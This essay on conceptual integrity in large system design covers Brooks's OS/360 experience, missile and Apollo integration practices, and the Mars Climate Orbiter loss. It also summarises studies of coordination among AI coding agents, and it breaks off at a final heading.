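# Conceptual integrity and the single chief architect in large system design

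## What conceptual integrity is and who can hold a design together

A system has conceptual integrity when all its parts reflect one set of design ideas. The term comes from Frederick P. Brooks Jr., who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s and then of their operating system, OS/360. Looking back on that work in *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) wrote that the critical need of large programming projects is to preserve conceptual integrity. The software writer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, considers conceptual integrity perhaps the most enduring lesson of Brooks's book for him, though he also points out that parts of the book have aged.

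Conceptual integrity is easier to recognise than to measure. Brooks explained it informally, and in a later book, *The Design of Design*, he added three principles: propriety (include nothing the purpose does not need), orthogonality (keep independent things independent) and generality (do not restrict a function without cause). Exman (2018) writes in *Software Conceptual Integrity* that the lack of a formal definition has been a serious obstacle to applying the idea systematically.

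### Three ways to fail

A small company sells a home heating controller. One team builds a battery-powered temperature sensor, another builds the wall panel that turns the boiler on and off, and a third writes the phone app.

The sensor transmits tenths of a degree, so it sends 21 degrees as 210. The panel's programmers expected whole degrees, so the panel reads the house as 210 degrees and never lights the boiler. This is a failure of **compatibility**, which means that the parts do not work together. The fault is obvious on the first cold day, and one line of code fixes it. Preventing such faults is still expensive. Brooks required every component of a programming system to match precisely defined interfaces in format and meaning, and to be tested with the other components in all expected combinations. He estimated that this made a component cost at least three times as much as a stand-alone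 program with the same function.

Once the units are fixed, the company finds a second problem. "Away" on the wall panel holds the house at 12 degrees until somebody presses the button again, while "Away" in the app turns the heating off until a chosen return date. Both functions pass their tests, but an owner who learned "Away" from the panel and uses it in the app in January may come home to frozen pipes. The product lacks **conceptual unity**, which means handling the same idea the same way everywhere, without duplicates or contradictions. Brooks cared about this mainly for the sake of users, who have to learn, remember and look up whatever the designers failed to make uniform. He preferred to leave out even a good feature if it did not fit the rest of the design.

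That preference means giving up some openness. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) places conceptual integrity and openness at opposite ends of a scale. Early Smalltalk and Lisp machines, complete computing environments built around a single language, are near the integrity end. Most programming today involves many specialised technologies and industry standards. If the heating company wants its app to control other makers' boilers, it can no longer decide alone what "Away" means.

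The third problem is the hardest to see. Management gave the sensor team a target of five years' battery life, and the team met it by sending a reading only every fifteen minutes. The panel now acts on old readings, so rooms overheat and the owner burns more gas. Sending a reading every minute would shorten battery life to two years but make a better product. The sensor team has no reason to do that because it would miss its target. The company needs somebody to make a **system-level trade-off**, which means deliberately making one part worse to improve the whole.

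This kind of failure occurred on OS/360, where managers limited each component's use of main memory but not its disk accesses. Programmers who exceeded their memory limit split their programs into pieces that the machine fetched from disk as needed. Brooks wrote that each "suboptimized his piece to meet his targets." When the project's performance simulator began to work, it showed one compiler processing five statements a minute.

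Ordinary tests find most incompatibilities, but somebody has to know both the panel and the app to find the two meanings of "Away". Correcting the battery target requires somebody who knows how a minute's delay affects another team's part and has the power to overrule a target that management has already approved.

### Architecture, implementation, module, interface

Brooks used *architecture* more narrowly than many programmers do now. He meant the complete specification of what the user of a system sees, which for a computer is the content of its programming manual. *Implementation* is how the system produces the specified behaviour internally. *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, the book's fourth chapter, illustrates the distinction with an example from Gerrit Blaauw, a colleague on System/360. The architecture of a clock consists of its face, its hands and its winding knob. A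 child who has learned these can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower. The mechanism that drives the hands and keeps them accurate is the implementation, and a clockmaker can change it without the child having to learn anything new. Similarly, IBM built some nine System/360 models with the same architecture but different implementations.

In the heating controller, the meaning of "Away" is architecture. The interval between sensor readings looks like implementation because few manuals would mention it, yet the owner feels its effect in the living room. Someone who controlled only the manual would catch the second failure but could easily miss the third. It is therefore safer to define the *architect* as whoever makes the design decisions that bind all the parts, visible or hidden, normally before or while the teams build them.

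A *module* is a part that a team can design and change without knowing the inside of the other parts. An *interface* is the agreed boundary through which two parts interact, and it covers more than plugs and data formats. Brooks described a programmer who slows down a function because statistics show that other programs rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on its speed. The colleague's part fails even though the format of the call hasn't changed, because speed was an unwritten part of the interface. One remedy is to settle such matters early in *design rules*, which are decisions that every team can see and that let each team design its module independently within them.

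*Coherence*, *integration* and *integrator* are also easy to confuse. Coherence is a property of the finished product. Integration is the work of making separately built parts function as one system by settling conflicts, checking and merging, and the integrator is whoever does that work. A company can integrate a product without making it very coherent. For example, an engineer might fix the temperature units and merge the three parts but still ship both meanings of "Away". Coherence can also outlast the person who planned it. Brooks's example is the cathedral of Reims, where eight generations of builders gave up ideas of their own to keep to the essentials of a plan that his guidebook credits to Jean d'Orbais.

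### What can carry a design

At Reims, a plan and the builders' habit of deferring to it held the design together. Brooks held that a coherent design must come from one mind or from very few minds in agreement. But several other things can hold a design together, and they differ in memory (how much of the design and its reasons they preserve, and for how long), authority (whether a team that disagrees has to give way) and capacity (how many questions they can handle).

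| Carrier | Memory | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Rich, reasons included; gone when the person leaves | Direct, if management backs it | One working day per day |
| A small group | Survives the loss of a member | Direct while the members agree | Larger, less the time spent agreeing |
| A written specification | Outlasts its writers; holds only what they wrote | None until somebody enforces it | Many readers, but only foreseen questions |
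| A set of rules | Durable, usually without the reasons | Strong where a machine checks every change | Any number of cases of the kinds it covers |
| An organisation with boards and procedures | Files, minutes and staff habits | Formal power to approve or refuse | Large but slow |

Large projects combine several ways of holding a design together. About ten people supplied the ideas in the System/360 manual, but only Blaauw and Andris Padegs wrote it. Writing a definition requires many small decisions that do not deserve a full debate, and Brooks thought that only one or two writers could make them consistently. He considered the manual necessary but not sufficient. It recorded the design, but people still had to settle disputes. Participants in a weekly half-day conference considered changes, and the chief architect decided when they could not agree. An annual session of about two weeks,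 which Brooks compared to a supreme court, dealt with about 200 remaining disputes, most of them minor.

Written documentation is also limited by how much people can read. On OS/360, every programmer received a copy of the project workbook, which held all the project's documents. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and the daily changes averaged about 150 pages. Keeping the copy up to date took a significant part of each working day until the project moved to microfiche.

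Recent evidence from AI coding agents, programs that edit software with little human help, distinguishes memory from authority more clearly. Such an agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write context files for it to load, which are plain-text notes on how the software is organised. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared the context files of 3,346 open-source projects with the actual code. They estimated that only 2.2% of the statements about where files and folders were located were real errors. Rules about which parts of the software may use which others were less accurate. The code already violated 33 of 184 such rules (18%) when developers wrote them down, and nearly all of those violations remained. Often the developers had described an architecture they wanted but did not yet have. The sample of rules is small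 and includes only those a program could check, but the result is a reason to doubt that written rules are enough without someone to enforce them.

An organisation can shape a design without anybody intending it. *Conway's law*, which the programmer Melvin Conway introduced in 1967, is the observation that organisations produce designs that copy their communication structures. People who design connected parts have to talk to each other to make them compatible, so gaps in communication between teams tend to reappear as gaps in the product. The mismatch over "Away" between the heating company's app and wall panel is in a part of the design where two teams did not talk.

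### How many conversations

More talking looks like the obvious cure, and in a small team it may be enough. Brooks explained with a short formula why it stops being enough. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Ten people form 45 pairs and 150 people form 11,175, so fifteen times as many people form about 248 times as many pairs. This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Fowler calls it. Brooks also counted the different groups that might need to coordinate, and that number does grow exponentially. He put it at almost 2ⁿ for n people. Ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

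Both counts are upper limits. Brooks applied the formula to work in which each part must be coordinated separately with every other part, and he gave reaping wheat as an example of work that needs no coordination. He also thought the purpose of organisation was to reduce the need to talk. If 150 people work in fifteen teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 675 pairs inside the teams and 105 between the leaders, or 780 in all. But every question between teams then passes through the fifteen leaders, who can become a bottleneck.

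Counting every conversation in an office is hard, but researchers can log every message between AI agents. In those logs, the formula proves a poor guide to actual traffic. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of up to sixteen agents wrote small programs. Direct messages grew almost quadratically with team size before levelling off in the largest teams, and much of that growth came from a round of introductions early in the run. Traffic also depended heavily on the task. Nearly every agent talked to every other when each held a different piece of one specification, but the network stayed sparse when each owned a step in a chain. In chains of sixteen agents, each agent had direct message links with an average of 28% of the other fifteen.

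The pair count doesn't measure the resources a larger team uses either. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, also treat the formula as an upper bound. They varied the number of agents building web applications from one to 32. The amount of text processed per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total for the team rose throughout.

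The count also doesn't measure whether a conversation settles anything. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each owned one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed over whether to round the figures at every step or once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. The convention lay on the boundary between two agents' steps, neither agent owned it, and no one had the authority to decide.

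### The question for AI services

An *AI service* is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded time and resources. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and is then finished. The term comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed that many such services could together do what people expect of a single general AI. Suppose that one service writes the heating company's sensor software, another the panel's and a third the app, and that each does its own task well and then stops. Their outputs would still have to fit together. According to *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), coding agents already tend to produce code that is correct locally but drifts from the design of the whole. A published interface and a set of tests might be enough to make the outputs compatible. It is less clear what would give "Away"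 a single meaning or shorten the sensor's battery life for the sake of the house. It is also unclear whether that would have to be one integrating agent or could be a specification, a set of rules or a procedure that many services share.

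## Missile and space programmes make integration a separate job, from 1954

In May 1954, twenty years before Brooks published his book, the US Air Force made the Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile, its highest development priority. Separate firms would design the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone at the same time, and every test flight would use up a missile. The general in charge, Bernard Schriever, had to decide who would make the parts work together, which was the heating company's problem on a far larger scale.

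### Why Atlas had a separate integrator

The Air Force usually hired a prime contractor, a firm that builds the main structure and is responsible for the parts other firms make. On Atlas that would have been Convair, which had worked on the missile since 1946. Schriever instead chose the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which two former Hughes Aircraft managers had just founded. The historian Stephen B. Johnson gives several reasons in *The Secret of Apollo*. Schriever thought Convair was keeping guidance and electronics for itself despite having little experience in either. He also believed the Air Force lacked the expertise to run the programme, while Ramo-Wooldridge could recruit scientists without following civil service rules. Ramo-Wooldridge was also easier to direct because it had few other contracts and no factory.

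Ramo-Wooldridge's lack of a factory also mattered because a firm that judges other firms' designs while hoping to sell its own has a conflict of interest. In February 1955 the Air Force therefore barred the company from producing hardware for any ballistic missile programme it advised on. The aircraft industry still objected because it feared stronger Air Force control and a new competitor with inside information. Johnson thinks both fears were justified.

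Working with the Atomic Energy Commission, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers soon found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 1.6 tonnes instead of 3.2. Every kilogram at the top of a missile needs many kilograms of propellant and structure beneath it, so the required weight of the launch vehicle fell from about 209 tonnes to 109, and the number of engines from five to three. A team told only to build better engines would not have found that saving. The firm also recalculated the Martin Company's flight path for the Titan missile and gained 600 miles of range, as much as a 10% cut in weight would have given.

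By October 1956 Ramo-Wooldridge and the Air Force had agreed on the firm's job. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, lists three functions: solving interface problems between subsystems, overseeing detailed design to ensure that the whole weapon met its objectives, and setting and monitoring milestones. Air Force officers remained responsible for contracting. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical directives, but its staff often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings, and many design changes left no contractual record. Procurement officers later found that the directives did not match the actual work, and costs rose sharply.

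Colonel Edward Hall, Schriever's senior rocket engineer, took his post only on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge had no authority over him or his contractors. He believed that building a missile was not a scientific job. Five of the eight flights in the first Atlas test series failed, which gave his view some support.

Integrators with less power did worse. In 1957 the Air Force set up an office to coordinate its air defence systems, including the SAGE network of radars and computers. The office's chief, a colonel, assured the three commands involved that it would not direct them. It could only make recommendations, and it never worked out how to fit the services' radars, aircraft and missiles together. In Europe, the launcher organisation ELDO tried to assemble a rocket from stages built by different countries, but it had no power to place contracts or direct the engineering. When the Germans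 and Italians first connected their portions, the rings had different diameters. Every multistage ELDO flight failed, and Johnson attributes all but one of those failures to interface difficulties. ELDO was handicapped by having to satisfy seven governments as well as by its weak secretariat.

### The instruments, step by step

Ramo-Wooldridge and its successors gradually turned integration into a set of written procedures. The first is the **flow-down of requirements**. Engineers start with one requirement for the whole system, such as delivering a one-megaton warhead over 5,000 miles to within one mile of the target. They split it into a few requirements for major parts, and keep splitting until each component and procedure has its own requirement that anybody can trace back to the original one.

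The reliability required of the whole missile limited how often each subsystem could fail. Johnson reports the calculation that a missile needed to succeed in 90% of ideal test flights to have an even chance in war, which meant that each subsystem could fail in only 2 or 3% of flights. For example, if a missile has four subsystems that must all work, and each fails independently in 2.6% of flights, the missile succeeds in 0.974⁴, or about 90%, of flights. If the guidance system alone failed in 10% of flights, the missile could reach 90% only if the other subsystems never failed.

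Once the requirements are divided, neighbouring teams need to agree on a boundary, which they record in an **interface control document**. It specifies details such as bolt positions, voltages, loads, data formats and the order of events. Owen Morris, in *Systems Engineering & Integration and Management for Manned Space Flight Programs*, describes how NASA prepared these documents. The integrators first drew up a tree of all the documents the programme would need. They put each one under formal control early, with many values still marked "to be determined", and working groups then filled in the numbers. Until then, the blanks served as a list of what two teams had not yet settled.

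Design documents help only while the hardware matches them. Investigators traced a number of missile test failures to mismatches between the design and the missile on the pad, which arose when people rushing to fix problems modified missiles without recording the changes. To prevent this, the Air Force established **configuration control** on its Minuteman missile in 1959, drawing on Boeing's practice with aircraft. If a power engineer wants to raise a supply from 5 volts to 7, for example, the engineer files a request, and every team whose equipment uses that supply works out what it would have to alter. The request must also include the added cost and delay. A board with members from all the affected organisations then accepts or rejects it. The drawings, hardware, test procedures and contract all change together if the board accepts. A contractor that makes the change without approval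 has to cover its cost.

**Design reviews** required every team to answer the same questions at fixed points. In Morris's account, the requirements review comes first and checks whether the specification is sound. The preliminary design review checks whether the proposed designs are compatible across their interfaces, and the critical design review examines the detailed design. A certification review then covers the hardware and software as built. Before each major review, the integrators try to complete a full analysis of the system. On the Space Shuttle, they modelled the vehicle, worked out how its structure would vibrate, calculated the loads on each element and checked the stresses. A team could pass its own tests and still learn at this stage that another team's redesign had increased the loads on its element.

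The last instrument is the **budget** for mass, power or another shared resource. Each subsystem gets an allowance. The programme also keeps a reserve because early estimates are nearly always uncertain, and who holds that reserve matters a great deal.

### One reserve or four

Suppose a spacecraft has four subsystems, and the mass estimate for each has a standard deviation of 10 kg. If each team holds a reserve of two standard deviations, or 20 kg, to protect itself, the spacecraft carries 80 kg of reserves.

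If one person holds a common reserve instead, it can be smaller, because one team's overrun will often coincide with another's saving. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the total is 4 × 10² = 400 and its standard deviation is √400 = 20 kg. A reserve of two standard deviations is then 40 kg, half of what the teams would hold separately.

The smaller, common reserve is also safer if the teams cannot lend to each other. With normally distributed errors, a two-sigma reserve is enough about 97.7% of the time. The chance that four separate reserves are all enough is 0.977⁴, or about 91%. Some team therefore runs short in roughly one project in eleven, compared with about one in 44 for the common reserve.

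This result assumes that the estimates are right on average, the standard deviations are realistic, only the total mass matters (not, say, where it sits), and the errors are independent. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If a harsher vibration requirement makes all four subsystems heavier at once, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance is 400 + 12 × 0.5 × 100 = 1,000 and the common reserve has to be about 63 kg. With perfect correlation, it has to be 80 kg and no longer has any advantage. Real estimates are not right on average either. Morris writes that programmes are frequently sold on optimistic figures and then use up their margins early to solve cost and schedule problems, which makes the programmes more expensive in the end. He recommends starting with large margins and using them at a prudent rate.

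The holder of the reserve must therefore know how each team arrived at its estimate, which errors share a cause, and what each team would have to give up to remove a kilogram. They also need the authority to refuse a request, take back an allowance that a team no longer needs, and order one team to save weight for another's benefit. Otherwise the teams have an incentive to pad their estimates, and the 80 kg returns as hidden padding.

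### Polaris and Apollo

The US Navy's Polaris programme, which put ballistic missiles on submarines, kept integration inside the Navy's Special Projects Office instead of hiring a firm like Ramo-Wooldridge. The office became famous for PERT, a computerised method that links a project's tasks in a network to find which delays would hold up the whole project. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. Sapolsky writes elsewhere that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. Laufer (2014) quotes the management scholars Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday as writing that "PERT was not actually used to build the system".

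The myth about PERT was still useful, because PERT's reputation protected the integrator's authority by keeping comptrollers from reopening its decisions. Schriever got the same protection by other means. In 1955 he showed his superiors that a missile test facility needed 38 separate approvals or concurrences, and he obtained a procedure that required one approval of one development plan a year. The Polaris programme also made at least one large trade-off that no subsystem team had the authority to make. To get the first submarine on patrol in 1960, the Navy accepted a missile with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of the 1,500 it had wanted.

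Apollo was larger still, employing by Johnson's figures some 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors and 200 universities. NASA's Houston centre managed the spacecraft, the Marshall centre in Alabama the rocket, and the Kennedy centre in Florida the launch. Headquarters at first tried to build up its own engineering staff with outside help. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, AT&T formed a new firm, Bellcomm, which began supporting headquarters' technical decisions in March 1962. Morris, who later ran systems integration for the Space Shuttle, writes that Bellcomm led the integration work for a time, but that NASA ended this arrangement after the centre directors had lost much of their responsibility and relations with headquarters had turned adversarial.

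The arrangement that lasted relied on panels and working groups of specialists from every centre concerned. A panel planned the work in its field, followed its progress and either settled disputes or passed them up to management, but did no engineering itself. Morris says the best panels were chaired by the most qualified specialist, whichever organisation that person came from. When the chairs in later programmes came from the programme office's own staff, with less regard to qualifications, the panels lost standing and the quality of the work fell.

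NASA also limited the integration work by linking the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft with about 100 wires. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, wrote that "a single person can fully understand this interface" and cope with a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he guessed, the job might have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. Later programmes fit his guess. The Shuttle had more than ten times as many wires between its fuel tank and orbiter, and Morris calls the increase in integration work formidable.

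### The route to the Moon

Apollo's most important design decision was NASA's choice among three routes to the Moon. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a spacecraft straight to the lunar surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, astronauts would assemble or refuel the spacecraft near the Earth after two or more launches of a smaller rocket. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, a single launch would carry two craft to the Moon. Only a light lander would go down to the surface, while the other craft stayed in orbit with the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home.

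Leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip back to Earth in lunar orbit saves the propellant needed to land them and lift them again. Landing from lunar orbit and returning to it each need a change of speed of about 2 km/s, and the exhaust of a suitable engine leaves at about 3 km/s. By the rocket equation, a craft must start with *e*^(4/3), or about 3.8, times the mass it brings back to orbit. Each kilogram that makes the round trip to the surface therefore needs about 2.8 kg of propellant, even before counting tanks and engines.

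Lunar-orbit rendezvous made other parts of the programme harder. NASA had to develop a second crewed spacecraft, and the astronauts had to dock near the Moon, where nobody could rescue them if they failed. A team responsible for the crew capsule would have been unlikely to propose this, and the rocket builders at Marshall had long favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous. John Houbolt, the engineer who campaigned hardest for the lunar route, worked at a research centre in Virginia that was responsible for none of the main vehicles, so he could argue for it but not make the decision. Joseph Shea's systems office at headquarters had the options compared across the centres, Wernher von Braun gave up Marshall's preference in June 1962, and NASA announced the choice in July. This was a system-level trade-off, in which NASA accepted a more complicated spacecraft so that one rocket of a feasible size could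 do the job.

### The chief engineer and the lead systems engineer today

NASA says its systems engineering weakened somewhat after Apollo. In 1986 a study team under Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had directed first Minuteman and then Apollo, recommended strengthening it. NASA now divides the work among three roles that are easily confused.

The project manager is responsible for the outcome, including cost and schedule. According to the 2016 revision of the *NASA Systems Engineering Handbook*, a project's lead systems engineer usually directs the development of the system's architecture, divides requirements among the parts, defines interfaces, weighs design trade-offs and oversees verification. A large project may have several systems engineers, and on a small one the manager may do the work. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, likewise defines systems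 engineering as an approach that crosses disciplines, not as one person's post. In a 1996 INCOSE paper, Sarah Sheard counted twelve roles that people called systems engineering. One was the "glue" among subsystems, the person who looks for problems that no subsystem team owns.

On a NASA project, the chief engineer is usually a check on the other two. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the accident investigators recommended a technical authority funded independently of the programme. NASA's project-management rules now separate programmatic authority from technical authority in engineering, safety and health. The project's chief engineer typically holds the engineering authority, reports through the engineering organisation and is paid from outside the project's budget. The manager needs the chief engineer's formal agreement to accept a remaining technical risk to safety or mission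 success. If they disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command for a decision. The manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, so the chief engineer's objection does not always stop the work.

Chief engineers had a different job on the missile programmes. Johnson writes that a project's chief engineer typically coordinated changes and gave the final approval or rejection. NASA has since separated the power to shape a design from the power to object to it. This guards against pressure from a manager who wants to launch on time, but nobody at NASA quite corresponds to Brooks's architect. The lead systems engineer comes closest, but the manager can overrule that engineer's advice.

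### How NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it reached Mars because of an error in units, even though all of these instruments were nominally in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the orbiter's cost at $125 million. During its cruise, the orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters, and each firing nudged its path slightly. Software from the builder, Lockheed Martin, calculated the size of each nudge and passed it in a file to the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California.

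The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the file contained pound-force seconds, each equal to about 4.45 newton-seconds. When a firing delivered 10 pound-force seconds, the navigation software read the figure as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5 and underestimated the firing's effect. These small errors accumulated over nine months. The orbiter should have passed about 226 km above the surface on arrival, but it came in at about 57 km, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

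This was a failure of compatibility, the first of the three grades of coherence, and the same kind of mistake as the heating sensor's tenths of a degree. It lasted nine months because both testing and operations missed it. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the interface specification properly, and the verification process failed to confirm that the software met its requirements. Several anomalies in flight were signs of the problem, but the operations team did not recognise it because its members did not fully understand the spacecraft's design and communicated poorly with one another.

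According to the investigation board's list of contributing factors, which SpaceNews reported, nobody had fully informed the navigators how Mars Climate Orbiter's pointing differed from that of its predecessor, Mars Global Surveyor. The project also considered a final engine firing that would have raised the approach path, but did not carry it out. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, blamed "the failure of NASA's systems engineering, and the checks and balances in our processes", in a statement that SpaceRef reprinted in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

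The written interface was correct, but that was not enough. Somebody also had to compare the file with the specification before launch, and somebody had to be responsible for investigating odd results across both Denver, where Lockheed Martin built the craft, and California.

### Was Apollo's integrator a person?

Apollo did not have a chief architect in Brooks's sense. No one person specified everything a user of the system would see, and the panels had far more engineering knowledge than anyone at headquarters. The volume of proposed changes alone was too great for a single designer to handle. By NASA's count, the spacecraft's configuration control board held 90 meetings from June 1967 to July 1969 and considered 1,697 changes, about 19 per meeting. It approved 1,341 and rejected 356. These figures exclude many minor changes that lower panels had already dealt with.

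Yet at each level a named person could end an argument without a board vote. Low chaired the control board, and he later recalled in NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975) that he heard the arguments and then decided, usually on the spot. According to American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade*, when a materials review board questioned a decision about a cable, Low reminded its spokesman that the board could recommend approval or disapproval but could not approve changes itself. Low's own board then assessed all deviations, and Phillips in Washington made the final review.

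NASA later came closer to relying on procedures alone. On the Space Station Freedom programme in the 1980s, managers expected the main contractors to negotiate much of the detailed integration directly with one another. Morris reports that this did not work, because nobody had a clear lead and the contractors had no clear way to resolve differences. The station also had far more complicated interfaces than Apollo, which would have strained any arrangement. Boeing ran into related trouble on the 787 airliner after it handed much of the design to suppliers.

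Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who led Lockheed's Skunk Works, the secret workshop that developed the U-2 spy plane, tried instead to make the organisation small enough for one person to run. In 1943 his team designed and built the prototype of the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. He later condensed his practice into fourteen rules. The first gives the manager practically complete control of the programme. The third restricts the number of people connected with the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25% of the normal number. Other rules call for a simple drawing system that makes changes easy, few reports, small project offices for both customer and contractor, and daily contact between the two instead of correspondence.

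Kelly Johnson's rules require more paperwork than their reputation suggests. Important work must be recorded thoroughly, and customer and contractor must agree the specification before they sign a contract. Johnson removed most of the procedures that exist because the people who need to talk work for different organisations in different cities. He could do that for an aircraft that a small group designed next to the shop that built it. His rules are also a successful manager's account of his own successes, so we cannot learn from them how often small teams with powerful leaders failed.

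Apollo could not have met the third rule. It involved too many kinds of engineering for one person to understand and too many firms to fit in one building, so it spread the knowledge across panels and documents. It spread the authority to make decisions much less widely. Kelly Johnson had both the knowledge and the authority, while Low and Phillips had mainly the authority and relied on others to identify the questions they needed to decide.

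## OS/360 and Brooks's argument for one mind, 1961–1975

In 1961, IBM was selling several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. A customer who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite much of its software for a larger one. At the end of that year, an internal committee recommended a single compatible family, which IBM announced in April 1964 as System/360. Brooks managed the development of the machines and then, from 1964 to 1965, of OS/360, the operating system that runs customers' programs and divides the machine's memory, disks and printers among them. He wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* partly to explain why managing the two projects had been so different.

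### One manual, some nine machines

The System/360 models differed greatly in price and speed, but they could run the same programs because every team worked from one manual, *Principles of Operation*. Brooks particularly admired its appendix, in which Blaauw set out the limits of compatibility, listing the points on which two models, or even two copies of the same model, could behave differently. Engineers need such a list as much as the rest of the manual, because they can save money where differences are allowed.

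Brooks thought the System/360 architects had two almost unprecedented advantages. The schedule of the new hardware technology gave them enough time, and building several models at once gave them as much political power as the implementers. On most computer projects, someone eventually finds that the machine and the manual disagree, and managers usually change the manual because that is quicker and cheaper. On System/360, changing the manual to suit one faulty model could have meant altering every model whose engineers had followed it, so correcting the faulty model was often cheaper. Brooks recommended the same discipline for programming languages, with at least two teams building compilers from the start.

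### Ten architects or 150 implementers

In *The Surgical Team*, the third chapter of his book, Brooks puts the peak workforce on OS/360 at more than 1,000 people and the effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. Early in the project, he and two of his managers met one night to decide who would write the external specifications, which Brooks called the architecture.

The architecture manager said his ten people could write the specifications properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program, the core of OS/360, said his 150 people could write good, practical specifications on schedule if the architects coordinated them, and that otherwise they would sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the 150 would also finish three months late, and that their work would be much worse.

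Brooks gave the job of writing the OS/360 specifications to the 150-person control program team. They finished three months late, and he judged the quality much lower than the architects would have achieved. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, he calls this a multimillion-dollar mistake. He also writes that the design's lack of unity made the system much more expensive to build and modify, and he estimates that it added a year to debugging.

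The specifications were finished three months late on a seven-month schedule, so they took ten months, exactly what the architects had asked for. IBM gained no time by using fifteen times as many people. The architects' plan required 100 person-months, ten people for ten months, while the 150 people IBM used could have spent at most 1,500. The actual figure may be lower, since Brooks doesn't report how many of the 150 worked on the specifications full time.

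The finished product was late, used more memory than planned, and cost several times what IBM had estimated. It did not perform well until several releases after the first. Brooks located most of the flaws in the control program and fewer in the compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. This fits his explanation, because a compiler team usually works from a language definition that others have already settled. But compilers are also smaller and were more familiar to programmers, which could also explain the difference. Brooks took the blame for most of the flaws, which dated from his own time in charge. He also noted that OS/360 later became quite reliable and widely used, and that other companies copied several of its ideas.

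The architecture manager correctly predicted what the 150 people would do, but nobody tested his promise about his own ten. Brooks warns elsewhere in the book that programmers are too optimistic about schedules, so the architects might have been late too.

### From ease of use to one mind

Brooks's general argument starts from the purpose of a programming system, which he takes to be making a computer easy to use. Such a system saves users time because they can ask for a complicated function in a few words, but they also spend considerable time learning and remembering what it offers and looking up the rest. Brooks estimated that the external description of a programming system was ten to twenty times as long as that of the computer itself. He concluded that the ultimate test of a design is the ratio of function to conceptual complexity. OS/360's builders were proud of how much it could do,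 while the builders of a time-sharing system for a rival computer, the PDP-10, were proud of how few concepts theirs needed. Brooks thought each group had achieved only half of the goal.

Brooks gives good but limited reasons for this step. He offers no unit for function or complexity, so nobody can calculate the ratio. Taken literally, the ratio would also favour a system that did one trivial thing with one simple idea. Brooks avoids this problem by comparing systems at a given level of function. He also assumes that ease of use matters most, and a customer who needs speed or reliability may disagree.

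Brooks argues that a good ratio requires unity of design. Suppose a system has 20 commands with four options each. If the options have the same names and meanings everywhere, a user has to learn 20 commands and four options, or 24 things. If every command has its own options, the user has to learn 100 things to get the same functions. Brooks adds that having few concepts is not enough. The programming languages TRAC and Algol 68 had few basic elements, but programmers had to combine them in roundabout ways and also learn customary usage. He wants every part of a system to reflect the same philosophy and balance competing aims in the same way.

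Brooks argues this step well too, but only from the user's side. He also blames poor conceptual integrity for the extra year of debugging, which is a problem for the builders. Builders may well work faster on a uniform system, but he does not explain how he arrived at a year.

The argument gets its force from Brooks's next claim, that conceptual integrity requires the design to come "from one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". He asserts this without arguing for it. He comes closest to an argument in other chapters, where he observes that writing a manual involves countless small decisions and that equal partners have to negotiate or compromise when their judgements differ. These observations suggest that a few people can produce a unified design more easily than many, but they do not show that a larger group could not do it with a good plan, strict rules or somebody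 to settle disputes.

Brooks then supports the need for many hands with arithmetic. He imagines a team of ten excellent programmers building OS/360. He assumes that each is seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that the smaller team gains another factor of seven because its members spend less time communicating. The 5,000 person-years then become

5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years.

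Brooks meant both factors of seven as generous upper bounds. With factors of three instead, the team would need about 56 years. He feared that even a product finished in ten years might be obsolete.

If a few people must design a system that many people build, design and building have to be separable. Brooks argues that they are, with a few architects specifying what the user will see and many implementers deciding how to make it happen. He bases this on experience, having seen the separation work on System/360 and on Stretch, an earlier IBM supercomputer, and having seen OS/360 suffer without it.

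Brooks also had to answer the complaint that 150 people would have had nothing to do for ten months. Implementers, he writes, can begin with a rough idea of the functions and firm targets for speed and memory. They can design the internal tables, choose algorithms and build tools while the architects finish the manual. He claims that a system built this way takes less time to assemble and test. His reply depends on the rough idea being nearly right, because the implementers may have to throw away work if the architects later change something important.

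### How the word reached a thousand people

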